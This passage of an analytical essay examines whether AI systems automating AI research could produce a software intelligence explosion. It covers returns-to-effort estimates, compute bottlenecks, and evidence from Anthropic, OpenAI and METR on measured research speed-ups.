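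Language models fit part of Chollet's account, since they became capable by absorbing a culture's writing. But this also means they start with much of what Chollet thought an isolated mind would lack, and can use the same books and software people use.

Some sceptics now accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but they think a system gets good only at what it can practise, and that AI companies don't have the data to let their models practise most things. In their view, learning from fewer examples won't solve this. Models would have to go out and do each kind of work, which is slow and expensive. Chalmers had already noted in 2010 that an explosion in programming ability might not bring other abilities with it.

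Patel accepts that current models are narrow. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, he says, but can't replace his video editor. But it is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything, and he expects automated research to produce a similar improvement in one year. Learning methods also tend to spread beyond their first use. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also works for images. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, goes further. In *We could be 12 months away*, Patel's interview with him, he argues that people would have little chance of competing with a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

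The practice argument is right about contingent facts, such as how a particular hospital runs, which nobody can discover by doing research on algorithms. But a better learner may need far fewer observations, and may get some of its practice in simulations. How few observations it would need for a job like running a hospital is an empirical question, and success at mathematics is only weak evidence about it.

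### The disagreement in late 2026

By November 2026, some people on opposite sides largely agreed on how the loop would work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel brought together Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil said that their main difference was over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of computing power is fixed, and the supply of data that models did not generate is roughly fixed. AI systems become increasingly efficient at using both, and the feedback continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fades.

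Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this much more than a 10% to 20% chance within three years. Kokotajlo considers it more likely than not, and expects current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI systems do all the research.

Researchers could test part of this disagreement directly by holding computing power and human-written data fixed, letting AI systems look for better training methods, and measuring whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

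## How strong is the AI research loop today?

Until someone runs that experiment, the history of AI software is the main guide to whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use that history to estimate what would happen if AI systems did all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. By software they mean everything about an AI system except its hardware, including its training methods and data.

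### Returns to research effort

The answer depends on a number they call r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI research, for example because each AI researcher needs half the computing power. If S is the level of software and E is the total effort so far, then

$$S \propto E^{\,r}$$

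Suppose a company starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time, but ideas get harder to find and the number of papers needed triples, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

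Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and the following doubling takes four researchers just over a month. Progress speeds up even though ideas are still getting harder to find. In this model, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, though physical limits would eventually stop a real system.

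In general, each doubling of software multiplies total effort by $2^{1/r}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers share that work. If $T_n$ is the time the n-th doubling takes, then

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

This is less than 1, which means progress accelerates, whenever r is greater than 1. If the first doubling takes a month, the model gives these results:

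| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings completed in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 5 |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 12 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times | 0.82 times | No limit after 5.6 months |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 0.63 times | No limit after 2.7 months |

A loop that is losing speed can still produce fast progress for a while. If r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to the current pace of improvement in the leading systems, which includes gains from added hardware.

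### Estimates from past progress

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the work by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems. For research effort, they use the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year, which puts r at about 4. They advise treating this figure with a lot of skepticism.

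The research group Epoch AI made a more careful estimate for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of people who published on the subject. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjust these figures upwards because the figures leave out gains from fine-tuning and new abilities. Their best guess for r, before considering hardware, is between 1 and 4.

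The number of researchers is a rough measure of research effort, and an error in that measure can change the conclusion. If efficiency doubled seven times while effort doubled five times, r would be 1.4. But if better tools meant effort had really doubled eight times, r would be just under 0.9, and the loop would fade. The upward adjustments are also informal judgements, and each could double the estimate.

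### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the supply of chips grew throughout the period these estimates cover. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from larger experiments.

If progress depends equally on researchers and computing power, doubling the researchers with the same chips makes research only 1.41 times as fast. With r at 1.4, each doubling of software would then take 16% longer than the last, instead of 18% less time, so the loop would fade even though r is above 1.

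But better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If the compute needed for a useful experiment halves each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many, and the loop accelerates again. This doesn't help if useful experiments have to be about as large as the newest models.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu got opposite results in 2025 from two versions of their model, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the basic version, researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power. In the version that accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, adding researchers or computing power soon stopped helping unless the other increased too.

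Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could work around the shortage by designing experiments more carefully, stopping failed ones early and choosing methods that need little computing. Researchers could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But many past improvements may have been easy ones that each new generation of hardware opened up, and these would run out if hardware stopped growing. Assuming fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to between about 0.5 and 2 and put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%.

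Training takes time too. If the first training run lasts two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would take less than 20 months in total. If each takes 75% as long, the total would be less than eight months. Developers would have to use part of each efficiency gain to speed up training rather than improve models, so this bottleneck would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Davidson and Houlden's later model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also includes how far software is from its limits and how much effort is wasted when many researchers work in parallel.

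Some evidence suggests that chips are already scarce. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power they used in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI tracked fell by 59% in a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so researchers seem to have had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

### What the laboratories disclose

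The historical estimates describe research by people. Evidence on research by AI comes mostly from AI companies, which choose what to publish. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting of how much research AI does or how much of each model's improvement comes from an AI's ideas.

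By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*). Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argues that the increase still implies researchers get more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

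In September, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. According to the Los Angeles Times, "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. It doesn't mean that Claude chose the task.

OpenAI estimates from records of real work how often its agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give the agents.

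In mid-August, agents also ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked in OpenAI's research organisation. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a survey of 101 research staff in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's people to keep the agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but taken literally, the answer means that 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person.

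### A measured speed-up at Anthropic

Usage figures measure how much work AI systems do, but not whether that work makes models improve faster. METR addressed this question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Overall, it estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no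 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's employees estimated a much larger effect, saying in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, but the two figures can both be roughly right. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole project would go only 1.85 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

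METR's index covers well-specified tasks that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The biggest problem is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence would show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

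An outsider therefore has to trust METR's judgement, but Anthropic's own public account seems to have been more cautious than METR's. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, Anthropic has since warned investors that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company already meets it.

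OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. On its internal version of the same kind of index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and may rest on different tests, so they don't show that OpenAI benefits less from AI than Anthropic does.

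### Work with a check and work without one

The clearest cases of AI improving AI are ones where people chose the problem and a computer could score the answer. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, its uses included improving the training of the models it runs on. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1% by finding a better way to divide up a large calculation. The result was easy to check by measuring how fast the program ran. A model had improved its successor's training, but only slightly, since it would take 69 successive savings of this size to halve the training time.

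Anthropic regularly runs the same kind of test, asking each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These results show how quickly models have improved at a task with a definite score. They don't mean that Anthropic can train models 52 times as fast, because the size of the gains depends on how slow the original code was.

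Other parts of research have no such score. Someone has to decide which idea to test in a large experiment, whether a result from a small model will hold in a large one, and whether a benchmark measures anything useful. The experiment can show that a choice was wrong, but only after the company has used the computing power.

People still make most of these decisions. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that their work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

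Their success on particular kinds of work varies widely:

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Tasks agents complete without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving users | 25% |

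Whether results can be checked doesn't fully explain this pattern. Agents do worst at writing the code that runs a model, even though engineers can test that code. Some categories also overlap, and their tasks may differ in length.

A few signs suggest that AI has begun to contribute ideas as well. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are recollections from a handful of people, and researchers in other areas still credited people with every idea they named. If the recollections are accurate, though, a model helped design the next one, as the loop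 requires.

Complete research projects are harder still. In shadow evaluations in August 2026, AI agents had six days for each of two open-ended research questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two failures are weak evidence, since agents that succeeded half the time would still fail both attempts 25% of the time.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

A speed-up is not yet an explosion, because AI could make research twice as fast and then never raise that factor any further.

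Naam thinks the loop is far too weak for an explosion. In his September essay, he estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He also argued that benchmarks make AI look much more independent than it is. METR's tests suggested that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours, but agents inside OpenAI reached 80% only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. Anthropic's chart showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none entirely by itself.

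In a November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that the gap is widening. OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

These data are good evidence against treating benchmark results as a measure of research ability. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because an agent can speed up research without being reliable. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each time an agent attempts a step it has an independent 46% chance of success. If nobody checks its work along the way, it finishes the project about once in 2,400 runs. If someone can tell whether each step worked and have the agent retry the failures, finishing the project takes an average of about 22 attempts at individual steps. Retrying requires a quick check or a person's time, so it matters a great deal which steps have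 a check.

The difference between tasks may also explain much of Naam's gap. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI systems would succeed half the time on programming tasks that take people years, as long as the results are easy to check and the tasks need few new ideas. It predicted 90% reliability only on tasks that take hours or days. If this is right, both sides are describing real abilities and disagree about how much AI research resembles the tasks that AI does well.

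The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reaches the opposite conclusion to Naam's. One of its models, described earlier in 2026, starts from how much AI speeds up coding and assumes that this speedup grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, put the current speedup at a factor of 2. The evidence for that estimate ranged from a controlled study that found a gain of 4% to 20%, which METR thought was too low, to a survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers averaged a factor of 4.

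The group's forecasts depend heavily on this speed-up. In December 2025, it moved its forecast for the full automation of coding back by three to five years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this partly to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before then. METR later reported that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. In a November 10 update, all the group's authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

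METR's finding is a good reason to expect faster progress than METR expected in 2025. It's a weaker reason to expect an explosion, because comparing one recent year with an earlier period can't reliably show whether the acceleration is increasing. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and says it isn't confident. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks too.

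Even people who expect rapid progress disagree about when AI research will be fully automated. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of it happening in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as the default outcome. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is far more worried than the sceptic, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.
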